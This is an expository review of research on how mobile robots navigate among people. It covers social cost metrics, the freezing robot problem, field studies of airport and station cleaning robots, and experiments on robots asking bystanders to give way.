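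Adding social work to a planner's score generally lowered the measured social work and increased the distance from people. However, none of the differences in social work between planners was statistically significant, and with five runs per combination, only large differences could have reached significance.

The testbed measures social work per second. A robot can therefore improve its score by taking longer, because time spent far from people lowers the average. When the robot had to overtake someone, the dynamic window planner with a social work cost had the lowest figure, 0.96, compared with 1.28 for the same planner without it. But its successful trips took 50.4 seconds instead of 14.3. Multiplying the rates by these times gives rough totals of 48 with the social work cost and 18 without it.

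The same considerate planner did worst at a narrow turn, where a person had to come out of the passage the robot was entering. It failed in four of five runs because it stopped partway around the corner just as the person appeared. The version with no social cost succeeded every time. Volunteers rated the considerate planner 1 out of 5 for naturalness there, significantly below two of the other planners. *HuNavSim* (2023) reports similar behavior in simulation, where a planner using social work almost stopped when it was very close to people. The formula treats slowing down as considerate, but a robot that stops in a narrow passage gets in people's way.

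Another planner with a social work cost got through the turn in all five runs, averaging 16.5 seconds, so the social cost alone does not explain the failures. This planner belongs to a family that tends to steer around people while moving instead of stopping.

### Why a cautious robot freezes

A robot can also stop because it finds no safe way forward. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem.

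Suppose two people are walking toward a robot in a corridor 3 meters wide. Each person is half a meter wide, and they are centered 75 centimeters from opposite walls, which leaves a 1-meter gap between them. The robot is half a meter wide, so it would fit. Suppose also that it treats the people as moving obstacles that might drift sideways by up to 20 centimeters a second.

1. One second ahead, each person could be 20 centimeters nearer the middle, so the guaranteed gap is 60 centimeters. The robot still fits.
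2. Two seconds ahead, the guaranteed gap is 20 centimeters, and the spaces along the walls have shrunk from 50 centimeters to 10.
3. If the robot will meet the people in two seconds, every path forward crosses a place where someone might be. The planner rejects them all and the robot stops.

The people would probably have made room for the robot without thinking about it. The robot's prediction leaves this out because it doesn't account for how people respond to the robot.

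Predicting each person's path more accurately does not solve this. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument that a robot with no model of cooperation would freeze even if it knew everyone's exact path. If a group is walking shoulder to shoulder, such a robot would find no gap, because one will open only if the robot approaches and the group makes room.

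In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues therefore built a planner that predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together, with each adjusting to the others. It completed 488 runs in dense crowds. The robot can head for a gap that hasn't opened yet, because it expects people to make room. Without that expectation, freezing is hard to rule out. *Frozone* (2020), a method that does not assume people will cooperate, aims only to reduce freezing, in crowds of up to about one person per square meter.

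Mutual avoidance requires effort from bystanders, which is easy to overlook when the focus is on keeping the robot from freezing. The robot's plan relies on people making room, but it doesn't account for their effort unless the planner includes a penalty for it. Two robots with the same model of cooperation can therefore behave quite differently, depending on whether they use it only to find gaps or also to count the effort people make to open them.

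### People who don't meet the robot halfway

Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, tested how much people cooperate. They ran the same experiment at the University of Michigan, with a slim 24.5-kilogram robot, and at the LAAS laboratory in Toulouse, with a 227-kilogram one. After excluding some sessions because of technical problems, they had data from 80 people, 40 at each site.

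Two participants at a time built towers of colored blocks on six small tables around a space 3.5 meters square. The blocks they needed were on opposite sides, so they kept crossing the room. The robot moved between the same tables at no more than 0.3 meters a second, supposedly to monitor their progress. Each pair did this five times, for about three and a half minutes at a time. The robot used a different method of predicting where people would go each time, but the same planner with the same weights.

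| Method | What the robot assumes | Average error, Michigan | Average error, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | Nobody is there | – | – |
| Static | People stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Constant velocity | People keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| HST | People move as a neural network trained on pedestrian recordings predicts | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | People and robot adjust to each other | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

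Stratton and colleagues found that lower prediction error was associated with lower group productivity and had no significant relationship with discomfort. They had expected better predictions to improve both. The robot that ignored people completely reached its own goals fastest, and team productivity was higher with it than with HST or CoHAN. People also walked most smoothly around it, and one participant commented that it "seemed more predictable." However, participants reported more discomfort with it than with HST.

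The productivity result depends on an implicit bystander weight of 1. Team productivity was the unweighted average of the person's and the robot's goals per second, so a table reached by the robot counted as much as one reached by a person. A measure that gave people's progress more weight could have ranked the methods differently.

The team then used a measure called responsibility to estimate who acted to avoid a collision. It is positive when someone's movement helps avert a predicted collision, zero when they carry on unchanged, and negative when they move toward a more direct collision.

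| Site | Robot's responsibility toward people | People's responsibility toward the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.032 | −0.041 |
| Toulouse | 0.183 | 0.024 |

People took significantly less responsibility than the robot at both sites, and in Michigan they were on average slightly uncooperative. They often ignored the small robot or reached around it to place a block, and it sometimes got stuck near a table and repeatedly got in their way. Stratton and colleagues suspect that robot size explains part of the difference between the sites, though the sites also differed in other ways, including participants' ages.

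CoHAN assumes that both sides cooperate equally. Its predictions were much worse in Michigan, where people cooperated least, and Stratton and colleagues believe this is because the assumption failed. HST was trained on recordings that include uncooperative and lopsided encounters, and it seemed to perform better.

These results weaken the assumption of equal sharing more than the general idea of mutual avoidance. In hallway experiments that some of the same researchers ran at Michigan for *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, a related measure showed the opposite. The robot did only 9% to 23% of the avoiding, depending on how it moved, and people did the rest. The difference may arise because a person approaching a slow robot head-on can sidestep it easily, while a person who needs the table behind it has to wait or push in. A planner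 that assumes one fixed share will overestimate how much of the avoiding people do in some places and underestimate it in others.

The low figures are also not evidence of bad manners, because the participants had work to do and had not asked for the robot. If bystanders deserve a weight above 1, the robot should do more than half of the avoiding, so its planner should not depend on them to do an equal share. But if the planner assumes they will not help at all, the robot freezes again.

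### What the robot's efficiency costs people

Stratton and colleagues also looked for a tradeoff between the robot's movement and people's. At both sites, people walked faster in trials where the robot took less direct paths. In Toulouse only, people's paths were less direct when the robot moved faster, and discomfort was higher when the robot moved faster and more directly.

This fits the idea that an efficient robot shifts inconvenience onto others, but these are correlations from an exploratory analysis. Brisk walkers could instead be forcing the robot into detours. The figures also don't show the size of the trade-off, such as how many seconds people gain for each second the robot gives up, which someone choosing a weight would need to know.

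### Moving over early

Some considerate behavior interferes very little with a robot's task. In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested early lane changes by a delivery robot for the apartment buildings of Toyota Woven City, a development near Mount Fuji. When the robot detected someone coming from 8 meters away, it moved from the middle of the hallway to the left, the customary side in Japan.

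A pilot study with ten people helped the researchers choose the distance. Participants found a lane change at 6 meters uncomfortably close, and some found one at 10 meters confusing. They generally gave the lowest ratings to a robot that simply stopped. A stop can be hard to interpret, as Brown and colleagues saw when an airport robot stopped but was not yielding.

In the main study, 42 company employees walked 15 meters through a mock hallway and met the robot either head-on or at a blind corner. The team compared the early lane change with three behaviors that began at close range: steering around the person at normal speed, slowing down, and stopping. In head-on meetings, participants rated the early lane change safer (an average of 5.15 out of 7) and smoother (5.49) than all three. They also rated it more polite than steering around or slowing down, but not significantly more polite than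 stopping.

Yet travel times, relative to each person's normal walking speed, did not differ significantly between the four behaviors. If the robot's formula counted only delay, the early lane change would be worth nothing, although people clearly preferred it. One participant explained that when the robot moves away, "it gives me a sense of efficiency."

At the blind corner, the robot could not see people early enough for the lane change to help. No behavior was clearly better than the others, and many participants said they barely felt a difference. Some wanted a sign that the robot had noticed them, and others preferred it to do nothing special.

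The head-on result has some weaknesses. The lane-changing robot ended up 20 centimeters closer to the wall than the others, so participants may have been responding to the extra room as well as the early signal. They also worked for the company and imagined themselves as residents, who would be the robot's customers as well as its bystanders. Still, moving sideways should barely delay a delivery, so it would be a good choice even if the robot gives bystanders little weight.

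### Readable motion and distracted walkers

The early lane change may work partly because it shows people which side will be free. The Michigan hallway experiments tested this directly using legible motion, which is movement that lets an observer quickly work out what the robot is about to do.

Their model treats a walker as weighing up two possibilities, that the robot will pass on the left or on the right. If the robot is going left, the walker's confidence in that is

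P(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*c*/*λ*)).

Here *c* is how much better the robot's movement fits a pass on the left than one on the right, and *λ* stands for inattention. With *c* = 1, an attentive walker with *λ* = 0.5 is 88% sure, while a distracted one with *λ* = 2 is only 62% sure. To make the distracted walker 88% sure, the robot would have to raise *c* to 4, which means exaggerating its movement to one side. (The values are invented; the experiments did not measure anyone's *λ*.)

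In the first experiment, 45 people walked back and forth along a hallway 2 meters wide, placing stickers at each end, while a robot came the other way at 0.33 meters a second. Some versions of the robot signaled which side they would pass on. The best version, social momentum, adapted to the side the person seemed to be choosing and exaggerated its move to the other side. It assured a comfortable clearance 1.63 seconds before the robot and person were closest, compared with 0.28 seconds for a robot that did not signal. People also changed speed less abruptly around it and rated it more competent (5.75 versus 5.05 on a 9-point scale).

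One version of the robot chose its side at random and kept to it, so it often went against people's usual choice of side. People still walked more smoothly around it than around the robot that gave no signal. An early, clear signal is therefore useful even when it breaks a local norm, though participants rated the robot higher when it also adapted to them.

A second group of 45 people did the same task while listening to an audio passage and answering questions about it on a phone. They walked more slowly than the first group, at 0.96 meters a second instead of 1.11. Social momentum again made people's walking smoother than the robot without signals did, and it settled the passing side 2.35 seconds ahead instead of 0.81. But this group's ratings of the robots did not differ significantly.

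The researchers tested whether distraction changed the effect of the robot's motion and found no evidence that it did, so we can't conclude that distraction eliminated the difference in ratings. The second experiment does show that a robot can make walking easier for people whose questionnaire answers give little sign of it.

### What the measures miss about annoyance

Researchers who want to know whether a robot annoys people have to choose between measures that can give different results. Opinions improved in the Toyota hallway although travel times stayed the same, and the distracted walkers moved better without any improvement in their opinions. In the block-building study, people moved most smoothly around the robot that ignored them, but felt less comfortable with it than with HST.

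Social work does not resolve the disagreement. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to rate animations of 24 real encounters seen from above. Average distance to the nearest person, time spent very close to someone, and the robot's time to its goal all tracked some of the ratings. Social work did not, and the team calls it too noisy to be reliable. They acknowledge that watching an animation differs from having a robot approach you. But in *RESONATE*, where the raters had been in the room, social work also showed no consistent relationship with individual ratings. It may still help a planner choose better paths, even if it is a poor measure of how people feel.

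Even the questionnaires mostly measure something other than annoyance. People can find a robot competent, safe and polite and still be tired of stepping around it. The closest items are "frustration" and "disturbs me." Frustration is one of six scales in the workload survey that participants filled in for both the block-building study and the Michigan hallway experiments. Shiba and colleagues averaged "disturbs me" with four other items into a score for smoothness. None of the researchers asked participants how much later someone else's delivery should arrive to spare them the encounter, although the answer would bear directly on the bystander weight.

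The settings probably also kept annoyance low. Participants in the block-building study and the Michigan hallway experiments were paid, didn't need to be anywhere else and knew that the robot was part of an experiment. Sessions lasted at most 50 minutes in the block-building study and 40 in the hallway experiments. A single session can't show whether someone who meets the same robot in the same corridor every morning would stop noticing it or come to resent it.

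## Floor-cleaning robots in airports and stations

The volunteers in the corridor experiments had set aside time to walk around a robot, but travelers in an airport have flights to catch and bags to look after. The cleaning robots they encounter are commercial machines in regular use. Unlike a delivery robot, which only needs to get past people, a cleaning robot has to cover the whole floor, including the places where people are standing. It can usually return to those places later, because cleaning a floor is less urgent than delivering a customer's lunch.

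### Six hours of video

Brown and colleagues followed two cleaning robots in a large European airport during normal daytime hours. One robot was about chest-high and the other about hip-high. The airport's cleaners used the robots every day and decided where to run them. Two researchers filmed with handheld cameras, and for one session they also mounted a camera on the larger robot.

The team picked 40 clips, each between 10 seconds and 3 minutes long, from six hours of video. Some showed something going wrong, and others showed an encounter that was especially smooth, typical or odd. The team then chose 22 shorter clips to transcribe moment by moment.

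This method is good at establishing who moved first. If a traveler steps aside just as a robot turns, a slow replay can show which movement prompted the other, while a tally records only the step aside. It can't show how often anything happens, because the team chose clips for what they illustrated. It also gives only indirect evidence of how much people minded. The researchers interviewed cleaning staff but not travelers, so they relied on the video to judge whether someone was confused or amused. They also note that their visible cameras may have drawn extra attention to the robots.

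### Passengers coming off a plane

In one clip, the smaller robot sweeps in front of a closed gate and disturbs nobody. A few moments later, passengers from a newly arrived plane start to come through. The robot moves into the gate area and gets stuck in the crowd behind a luggage trolley. Passengers have to walk around it until the cleaning supervisor takes over and drives it away.

The robot stopped, so its sensors evidently detected the obstacles around it. But it behaved as if nothing about the gate area had changed in the last minute. As most travelers know, an open gate with a plane outside is about to fill with people. The passengers compensated by walking around the robot, and then the supervisor had to intervene. Stopping could not help, because a stationary robot in front of a gate is an obstruction.

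### A stop that nobody can read

Another clip shows two separate groups, a couple and a mother with her child, crossing a hall close together. A robot crossing their path stops directly in front of them. If it had kept going, it would probably have been out of the way by the time they arrived.

Both groups stop too. For a few seconds the robot gives no sign of moving, so the people set off around it, one group on each side. Then the robot starts again and moves into the path of the mother and child, turning slightly toward them. The mother has to pull the child along almost at a run to get past.

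The robot seems to have stopped because it detected people close ahead, but it did not take account of what they did next. Pedestrians who swerve also show others which way they mean to go, so another pedestrian would have held back or steered the other way. The mother had to hurry to compensate for the robot's movement.

Brown and colleagues call this the halting problem, a term from earlier research on self-driving cars that is unrelated to the halting problem in computer science. To yield is to let someone else go first, and stopping achieves this only if that person can tell that the robot has stopped for them and will wait until they have passed. A robot that has stopped in a hall may be letting someone through or may be stuck, and the two look alike from the outside. The halting problem is about how people interpret a stop, rather than why the robot stops, which is the freezing robot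 problem. A robot whose planner rarely freezes can therefore still confuse people whenever it pauses.

The confusion can delay people even when the robot is going to wait. Suppose a traveler loses 2 seconds by pausing to see what a stopped robot will do. A traveler who walks on at once loses no time if the robot stays put, but loses 5 seconds if it pulls out in front. Walking on is then faster on average only if the robot stays put more than 60% of the time. If robots at this airport pull out more than 40% of the time, sensible travelers will pause at every stopped robot, including the ones that are yielding.

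Silent stopping is common. *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* describes waiting silently as what a cleaning robot currently does when it detects an obstacle, and uses it as the baseline for testing robots that ask for priority. An obvious improvement is to add a signal. In *But Where Are You Going*, a study of mobile robots in logistics, workers cared most about how the robots moved, including whether a robot indicated that it had sensed them. Such a signal would have reassured the mother that the robot was not about to hit her, but she still would not have known who was to go first.

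A robot can also use too many signals. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel of experts who tested a sweeping robot in an underpass at the main station in Ulm, Germany. The panel warned that colors, blinking lights, projections, icons and speech together could overload people in such a confined space, though using more than one kind of signal also helps people who can't see or hear one of them. A robot could avoid much of this problem by staying still until the people it stopped for have gone by. Waiting would delay the robot by a few seconds, and after a few encounters people could rely on it to wait.

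### Queues, bags and doors

In a recording from the camera on top of the larger robot, three people are waiting in line at an airport café when the robot turns toward the gap between the first and the second. The man at the front steps forward and the two women behind him step back to let it through. The robot stops and wiggles left and right while all three stare at it. After a second or two, the second person moves again to widen the gap. The robot's steering wheel spins all the way to the right, then all the way to the left. Finally, the robot drives around the end of the queue instead, and the third person has to get out of its way.

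The robot had found a gap between two people that looked wide enough to clean. It did not recognize that the gap was part of a three-person queue and led only to a counter. The customers moved aside, but the robot never used the path they opened, so moving helped nobody.

The wiggling probably made matters worse. Naver Labs Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* reports that people in its experiments read meaning into every movement a robot made, including those made only to work out its position. The second customer may well have taken the wiggle as a request for more room.

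A planner with a social cost like those in the corridor tests might still have cut through the queue. That cost treats each person separately, so it doesn't distinguish two neighbors in a line from two strangers who happen to stand a meter apart. A robot has to recognize a queue before it can follow the norm against cutting through it.

A similar problem arose outside a busy toilet, where the robot caused its longest disruption. It went back and forth about a meter from the doors while people waited for their companions. Once it headed between a couple and their bags, and they had to snatch the bags out of its way. It then stopped in front of the door. The robot presumably treated a suitcase as just another obstacle with free floor around it. People see at a glance whose suitcase it is and would not normally walk between it and its owner.

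### Counts from two station studies

Field studies at stations better show how often people have to adjust. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2022), in *Findings From A Qualitative Field Study with An Autonomous Robot in Public*, sorted passersby's reactions to a cleaning robot at a train station. Most people noticed the robot. About a third ignored it, and about a quarter evaded it by changing their pace or path.

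Raab, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Pedestrian Behavior Around Autonomous Cleaning Robots in Public Spaces*, found that a much higher share of pedestrians changed direction, 273 of 498 (55%). They filmed two cleaning robots in an underground passage in Ulm over two days in August 2023 and coded the pedestrians' movements from about two hours of video. The smaller robot was about a meter tall and the larger about a meter and a half. Each drove in circles for half of the footage and back and forth in offset rectangles for the other half.

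| Condition | People | Changed direction | Of these, did so within 1.2 m of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller robot | 276 | 132 (48%) | 9 |
| Larger robot | 222 | 141 (64%) | 4 |
| Circular route | 247 | 119 (48%) | 4 |
| Rectangular route | 251 | 154 (61%) | 9 |

Raab and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference from the earlier study. The passage in Ulm had more room for people to move aside, and a person who curves gently around a robot while looking uninterested might be counted as "ignoring" it in one study and as adjusting in another. The second reason matters when measuring how much a robot disrupts bystanders, because people can not care about a robot and still walk further to get around it.

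Most of the changes were small and early. Of the 273 people, 168 turned by less than 45 degrees and only 16 by 90 degrees or more, and all but 13 began to turn when they were more than 1.2 meters away. Someone who drifts 1.5 meters to the side over 5 meters and drifts back over the next 5 walks an extra 44 centimeters, which takes about a third of a second. If all 168 people who turned slightly did this, they lost less than a minute in total during two hours of video.

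The percentages are rough. A second person recoded 12% of the data, and agreement on whether people had changed direction was 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The study also didn't count how many people change direction in that passage when no robot is there, so some of the 273 may have been avoiding each other. It found no significant difference in how phone users moved, but it had only 38 of them, and the coders agreed even less about who was distracted.

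The difference between the routes is still useful, because changing a route is easier than changing a robot. For every 100 people who passed, about 13 fewer changed direction when the robots drove in circles rather than rectangles. The rectangular route took up more space and had tighter, more frequent turns, any of which could explain the difference. The study did not compare how much floor the robots cleaned in the same time on each route, which an operator would also want to know.

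A cleaning plan can create a disruption that someone could have predicted from a drawing. The sweeping robot tested by Memmesheimer and colleagues drives parallel to a wall, about 2 meters from it, and turns on the spot at the end of each lane. During the turn, the passage between the robot and the wall is only about 60 centimeters wide, which is tight for a traveler with a suitcase. Moving the lane or the turning point might avoid the narrow gap without new sensors.

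The same project team proposed good measures of disruption, using video to time how long people took to adjust to the robot, how long each conflict lasted, and how long people took to cross a stretch of floor compared with a baseline. The team reported a cleaning speed of about 14.5 square meters a minute but no crossing times. Many passersby kept their distance anyway, partly because the testers had marked off the robot's work area.

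### How good is good enough?

Brown and colleagues ask this question about the airport robots and take the case for "good enough" seriously. The robots mostly avoided collisions and caused only short delays. People walked around them and carried on. The cleaners saved time, and the airport considered the robots a success.

Their first objection is that small frustrations add up, and will add up faster if robots become common. They also point out that people in public places cope well with disruption, stepping around spilled coffee and stalled tour groups every day. The fact that travelers kept moving therefore shows how adaptable they are, and is only weak evidence that the robots behaved well.

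The study did not measure the quantities needed to tell whether the frustrations outweigh the benefit. Suppose a robot saves a cleaner an hour per shift, and 1,000 travelers lose 2 seconds each. The cleaner gains 3,600 seconds and the travelers lose 2,000, so the robot is worth using at any bystander weight below 1.8. If it saves only half an hour because the cleaner has to keep an eye on it, the limit falls to 0.9, and the robot is not worth using even if travelers' time counts the same as the cleaner's.

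The second objection, that the robots relied on a lot of work by the staff, is therefore important. Cleaners had to position, maintain and watch the robots, step in when something went wrong, and sometimes re-clean areas the robots had already covered. Brown and colleagues conclude that the robots changed the cleaners' work more than they removed it. Although the cleaners aren't bystanders, any estimate of what the robot saves should account for their time.

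Even if the robots are worth having overall, these particular disruptions may not have been worth causing. At the gate, both the robot and the passengers lost time. In the hall, the robot would have done better to keep driving. At the café, it drove away without cleaning the floor between the customers. In all three scenes, a more considerate robot would also have been more efficient, so how much weight it gave bystanders hardly matters. As with the agent that walked off with the only key, the worst losses came from ignoring other people altogether.

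Avoiding bystanders sometimes means a robot does less of its task. Memmesheimer and colleagues also tested a litter-collecting robot on a public lawn in Munich. In one run it missed 7 of the 23 cigarette butts and bottle caps the testers had put out, mostly because it steered around people and skipped the ground near them. A park manager might accept the missed litter, or might send the robot back once the people have left.

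### Better perception, staff or quiet hours

Brown and colleagues would like robots to understand more of what is going on around them. A robot should adjust in turn when people adjust to it, recognize which people are together, and know what people use a place for. This would address the cause of all the scenes above. The researchers leave open how to engineer it, and it could create a new problem, since a robot that mistakes every cluster of people for a queue will leave much of the floor uncleaned.

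Part of the problem may be solvable without much perception. Café counters, toilet doors and gates don't move, so an operator could mark them on the robot's map as places to avoid when anyone is nearby. Naver Labs Europe found that even robots with limited sensing could negotiate short encounters and keep moving smoothly. A marked map would not have helped in the open hall, where the problem was the timing of the robot's stop and restart.

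Having staff take over needs no new technology, and it puts some of the burden on the organization that benefits from the robot. It worked at the gate, but only after passengers were already walking around the robot. To prevent that, someone would have to stay close enough to act within seconds, and a cleaner who did so all shift would have little time left for cleaning.

Cleaning at night avoids most encounters. The airport's cleaners already preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates tend to be less busy, and Raab and colleagues also recommend less crowded hours. But floors get dirty during the day, so an airport that wants a spill cleaned up at noon still needs a person or a robot working then.

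Gates are also quiet for long stretches between flights during the day, and the airport knows when planes are due. Suppose 150 passengers would each lose 2 seconds walking around a robot at their gate, a total of 300 seconds. If the robot stood idle elsewhere for 10 minutes until they had gone, it would lose 600 seconds, which is worthwhile only at a bystander weight above 2. If it cleaned another area and came back, it might lose only 60 seconds of driving, and leaving would be worthwhile at any weight above 0.2. If a robot can change the order of its work, keeping out of people's way can be worthwhile even when its owner gives bystanders little weight.

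Where there is no timetable, a robot could learn when a place is busy. *Toward Benchmarking of Long-Term Spatio-Temporal Maps of Pedestrian Flows for Human-Aware Navigation* describes a test in a university hall in December 2019, in which a robot planned its patrols using a model of how people move through the space over time. Near each of the robot's three stops, the researchers put up a sheet of paper with removable tags and asked people to pull one off if the robot had annoyed them by making them avoid it. An airport could do the same at its gates and compare the counts by hour. People in a hurry would probably be the least likely to stop and pull a tag, so a low count at a busy gate would not prove that few people minded.

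## Robots that ask people to give way or help

A cleaning robot that stops and waits in silence leaves people to guess what it needs. Some robots instead ask for priority, such as going first through a door, or for help with something they can't do, such as pressing a button. Asking removes the guesswork but interrupts the bystander, since even a person who says no has to stop and listen first.

### An elevator with room for one

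*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) tested a robot's requests for priority in an online experiment with 335 people. Participants imagined coming home in a hurry, with heavy shopping, to a high-rise with one small elevator. They watched a video in which a delivery robot arrived at the same time, and the elevator could take only one of them. Anyone who let the robot go first had to sit through a real 30-second wait before the study continued.

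The team varied three things. Participants first read a text that described the robot either as submissive, meaning it would give priority to humans, or as assertive, meaning it would not always do so. The robot then made a polite appeal ("Would you please let me go first?") or gave a command ("Let me go first!"). Either way, it added that it urgently had to deliver the food before it got cold. After the participant decided, the robot either waited for the next ride or entered first, even if the participant had refused.

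Each participant had already gone through the scene once without a request from the robot, so their choices with and without one can be compared. The table shows the share of people who chose to let the robot go first.

| Robot described as | Request | What the robot then did | Without request | With request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submissive | Appeal | Waited | 38% | 68% |
| Submissive | Appeal | Went first | 34% | 62% |
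| Submissive | Command | Waited | 34% | 50% |
| Submissive | Command | Went first | 34% | 56% |
| Assertive | Appeal | Went first | 48% | 83% |
| Assertive | Command | Went first | 40% | 65% |

In every group, more people gave way when the robot asked, although the rise from 34% to 50% was not statistically significant. The robot always gave its reason with the request, so these figures reflect the combined effect of asking and explaining.

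Polite requests probably work better than commands. In all three of Babel and colleagues' tests, people complied more often when the robot appealed to them than when it commanded them, on average 71% of the time against 57%. The differences were not statistically significant, but each test had only about 50 to 60 people per group.

The robot did best, at 83%, when people expected it to be assertive and it then asked politely and went first. The team concludes that expectations may matter more than wording. These participants may instead have seen no point in refusing, since they had read that the robot would not always give way and had just watched it go first. Their ratings are partial evidence against this, because they found the robot more acceptable, polite and trustworthy when it asked than when it didn't.

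Participants also said what they would do if a human courier behaved the same way. In the three groups with a significant difference, 72% to 86% would have let the courier go first, compared with 50% to 68% for the robot. Waiting delays the customer's food equally in both cases, so people seem to give an errand less weight when a robot is running it. They may have a good reason, since a human courier who waits loses time too. The comparison is weak, however, because participants saw the robot but had to imagine the courier.

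### People who said no

On average, participants accepted the robot less when it gave a command and less when it went first. A polite appeal did not make up for going first when people had expected the robot to wait.

These averages combine two groups that responded very differently. When the supposedly submissive robot asked politely and then went first, 38% of participants had chosen to go first themselves. The table compares them with the participants who had agreed to let the robot go first. Reactance is the anger and defiance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose.

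| Request from the "submissive" robot that went first | Participant's choice | Acceptance | Reactance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Let the robot go | 0.42 | 2.43 |
| Appeal | Refused | −1.20 | 5.60 |
| Command | Let the robot go | 0.01 | 3.13 |
| Command | Refused | −1.24 | 5.48 |

People who refused were about equally resentful whether or not the robot had said "please", presumably because it ignored their answer either way. A company that looked only at the average rating would miss how the people who objected felt.

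*Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) found that people trusted a robot more when they had control over what it did. In this laboratory study, twenty participants solved puzzles inside a taped "comfort zone" that reached about a meter from their chair. A humanoid robot had to enter the zone to scan their work. In some rounds it asked permission, and in others it entered without asking. Explanations of why it had to come closer had no significant effect on trust, though a study this small could easily miss a small effect.

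### Fifteen ways to get someone to move

Babel's group had earlier compared fifteen strategies in two online experiments, reported in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots*. In the first, 61 people, mostly students, imagined putting luggage into station lockers while standing where a robot needed to clean. In the second, 93 people imagined preparing for a party in a kitchen that a robot wanted to vacuum. Participants in both watched videos of the robots driving, read what each robot would say or do, and chose whether to move.

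Polite strategies worked well at the station. When the robot offered to thank people loudly enough for others to notice, 86% said they would move, and thanks and apologies did about as well. When it got louder to draw attention to the person in its way, only 41% said they would move, and 11% said they would not move at all. People were most afraid of the robot when it repeated "Get out of the way!" three times, threatened to call security, or drove forward until it touched their luggage. A plain "Step aside!" did no better than waiting silently.

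People were less willing to move in their own kitchens. A robot that first asked them to step aside and then to leave persuaded 46%. Saying "Thank you for leaving the kitchen" persuaded only 26%, probably because the robot was assuming they would agree. About a third refused when the robot gave a command or threatened to go on strike, and nine people wrote that they would switch it off.

People in both places found no strategy more acceptable than waiting, though they found polite requests and explanations about as acceptable. The team recommends explanations for both settings. It also recommends humor for public places, even though the station robot's joke (a promise of good weather tomorrow) was neither effective nor well accepted. About twenty people rated each strategy at the station, so the individual percentages are rough.

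At home, people were more likely to comply with requests they found more acceptable. There was no such link at the station, where people complied with rude requests more when they felt the robot had more power over the situation. The researchers suggest that people in public may obey a robot they disapprove of because they feel watched and in a weaker position.

The researchers add that a robot in a crowded place should check whether a person is able to move before asking them to. Otherwise, someone who can't move because of a disability or a lack of space would have to explain that to the robot in front of strangers.

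### Asking the same person again

Babel and colleagues cite two studies as evidence that giving a reason makes a request more persuasive, including the group's virtual-reality study of a home robot, *Step Aside!* (2022). But a reason may stop persuading someone who has heard it every day for a month.

In *It Will Not Take Long!*, Babel, Hock and colleagues (2022) had 103 people deal with the same household robot six times over two online sessions. The robot made an appeal, gave a command, or played down its request, and it either thanked people who complied or did not. Playing down the request and then thanking people worked best. It was the only combination where people said they would comply with the robot about as often as with a member of their household. Trust in the robot rose over time.

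This is encouraging, but two sessions can't show what happens over months. Playing down a request also works only as long as what the robot says is true. If it says the vacuuming won't take long and it takes twenty minutes, people will presumably stop believing the robot.

In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021) varied how often a robot asked for help. In a virtual office, 140 people played an IT worker with tasks to finish on time, while a mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. People helped correctly in response to 29.3% of its 1,260 requests, clicked "Can't help" in response to 21.3% and ignored 45.3%.

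The team used the results to estimate the chance that a person will help:

P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*f*)), where *f* = *h* + *c*₁ + *c*₂*b* + *c*₃*b**ρ*.

Here *h* is how helpful the person generally is, and *b* is how busy they are, from 0 for free time to 1 for no time to spare. The frequency of asking, *ρ*, is the share of the robot's last five meetings with the person in which it asked for help. The *c*s are constants the team estimated from the data. Frequency appears only in a term multiplied by busyness, so it has no effect on someone with free time, but busy people helped a robot less if it asked often. A robot that asks only when people aren't busy may therefore be able to ask fairly often without losing their goodwill.

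### Does urgent work earn priority?

Babel and colleagues suggest that people may need to change how they think about robots. Service robots increasingly do jobs that people used to do, and a robot that always defers may do those jobs badly. If a robot carrying urgent medication gives up the elevator to a bystander, the person who needs the medication may suffer. They ask whether such robots should have some right to priority, perhaps because they act on behalf of people. They also worry that treating robots as inferior encourages people to obstruct them.

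The opposing view is that people owe a robot nothing if they have no part in its task. Most participants in the elevator study saw the robot as a machine, an assistant or a tool, and such things usually wait for people. Babel and colleagues themselves acknowledge some dangers of assertive robots. An older person may need the elevator more than the robot does, or may be unable to stand for long. They say people should perhaps always be able to refuse without fearing consequences such as shame.

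Cheon and Shin's *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) describes delivery robots in Seoul that rarely moved to avoid people, who consistently had to make way. The robots used their horns and voices almost exclusively on people. One honked repeatedly at a leaflet distributor who was looking at a phone, but silently drove around a barking dog. Cheon and Shin call the expectation that people will yield "robot privilege."

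If a robot can drive around a dog, it can often drive around a person too. Then it doesn't need to ask, and asking only shifts the inconvenience of the detour from the customer to the pedestrian. At the elevator there was no way around, so asking was easier to justify.

There is too little evidence on urgency to support the argument. Babel and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Boos, Sax and Reinhardt on urgency as a justification for dominant robot behavior. They say it showed that people were less willing to help a robot even when its task seemed more urgent. But they also cite it to explain why they chose food delivery for the elevator experiment, since nearly everyone might give way in an emergency. Both can be true if people make an exception for emergencies but not for errands that are merely pressing. Nanavati and colleagues list urgency among the factors that earlier research found make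 people more willing to help a robot. The elevator experiment can't settle whether urgency matters because its robot gave the same reason every time.

People can be in a hurry too. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) studied robots in emergency evacuations. In narrow spaces, people preferred a robot that hid out of the way. They ranked a robot that froze third of four. They ranked the robot that took the shortest path last and rated it the most obstructive and selfish.

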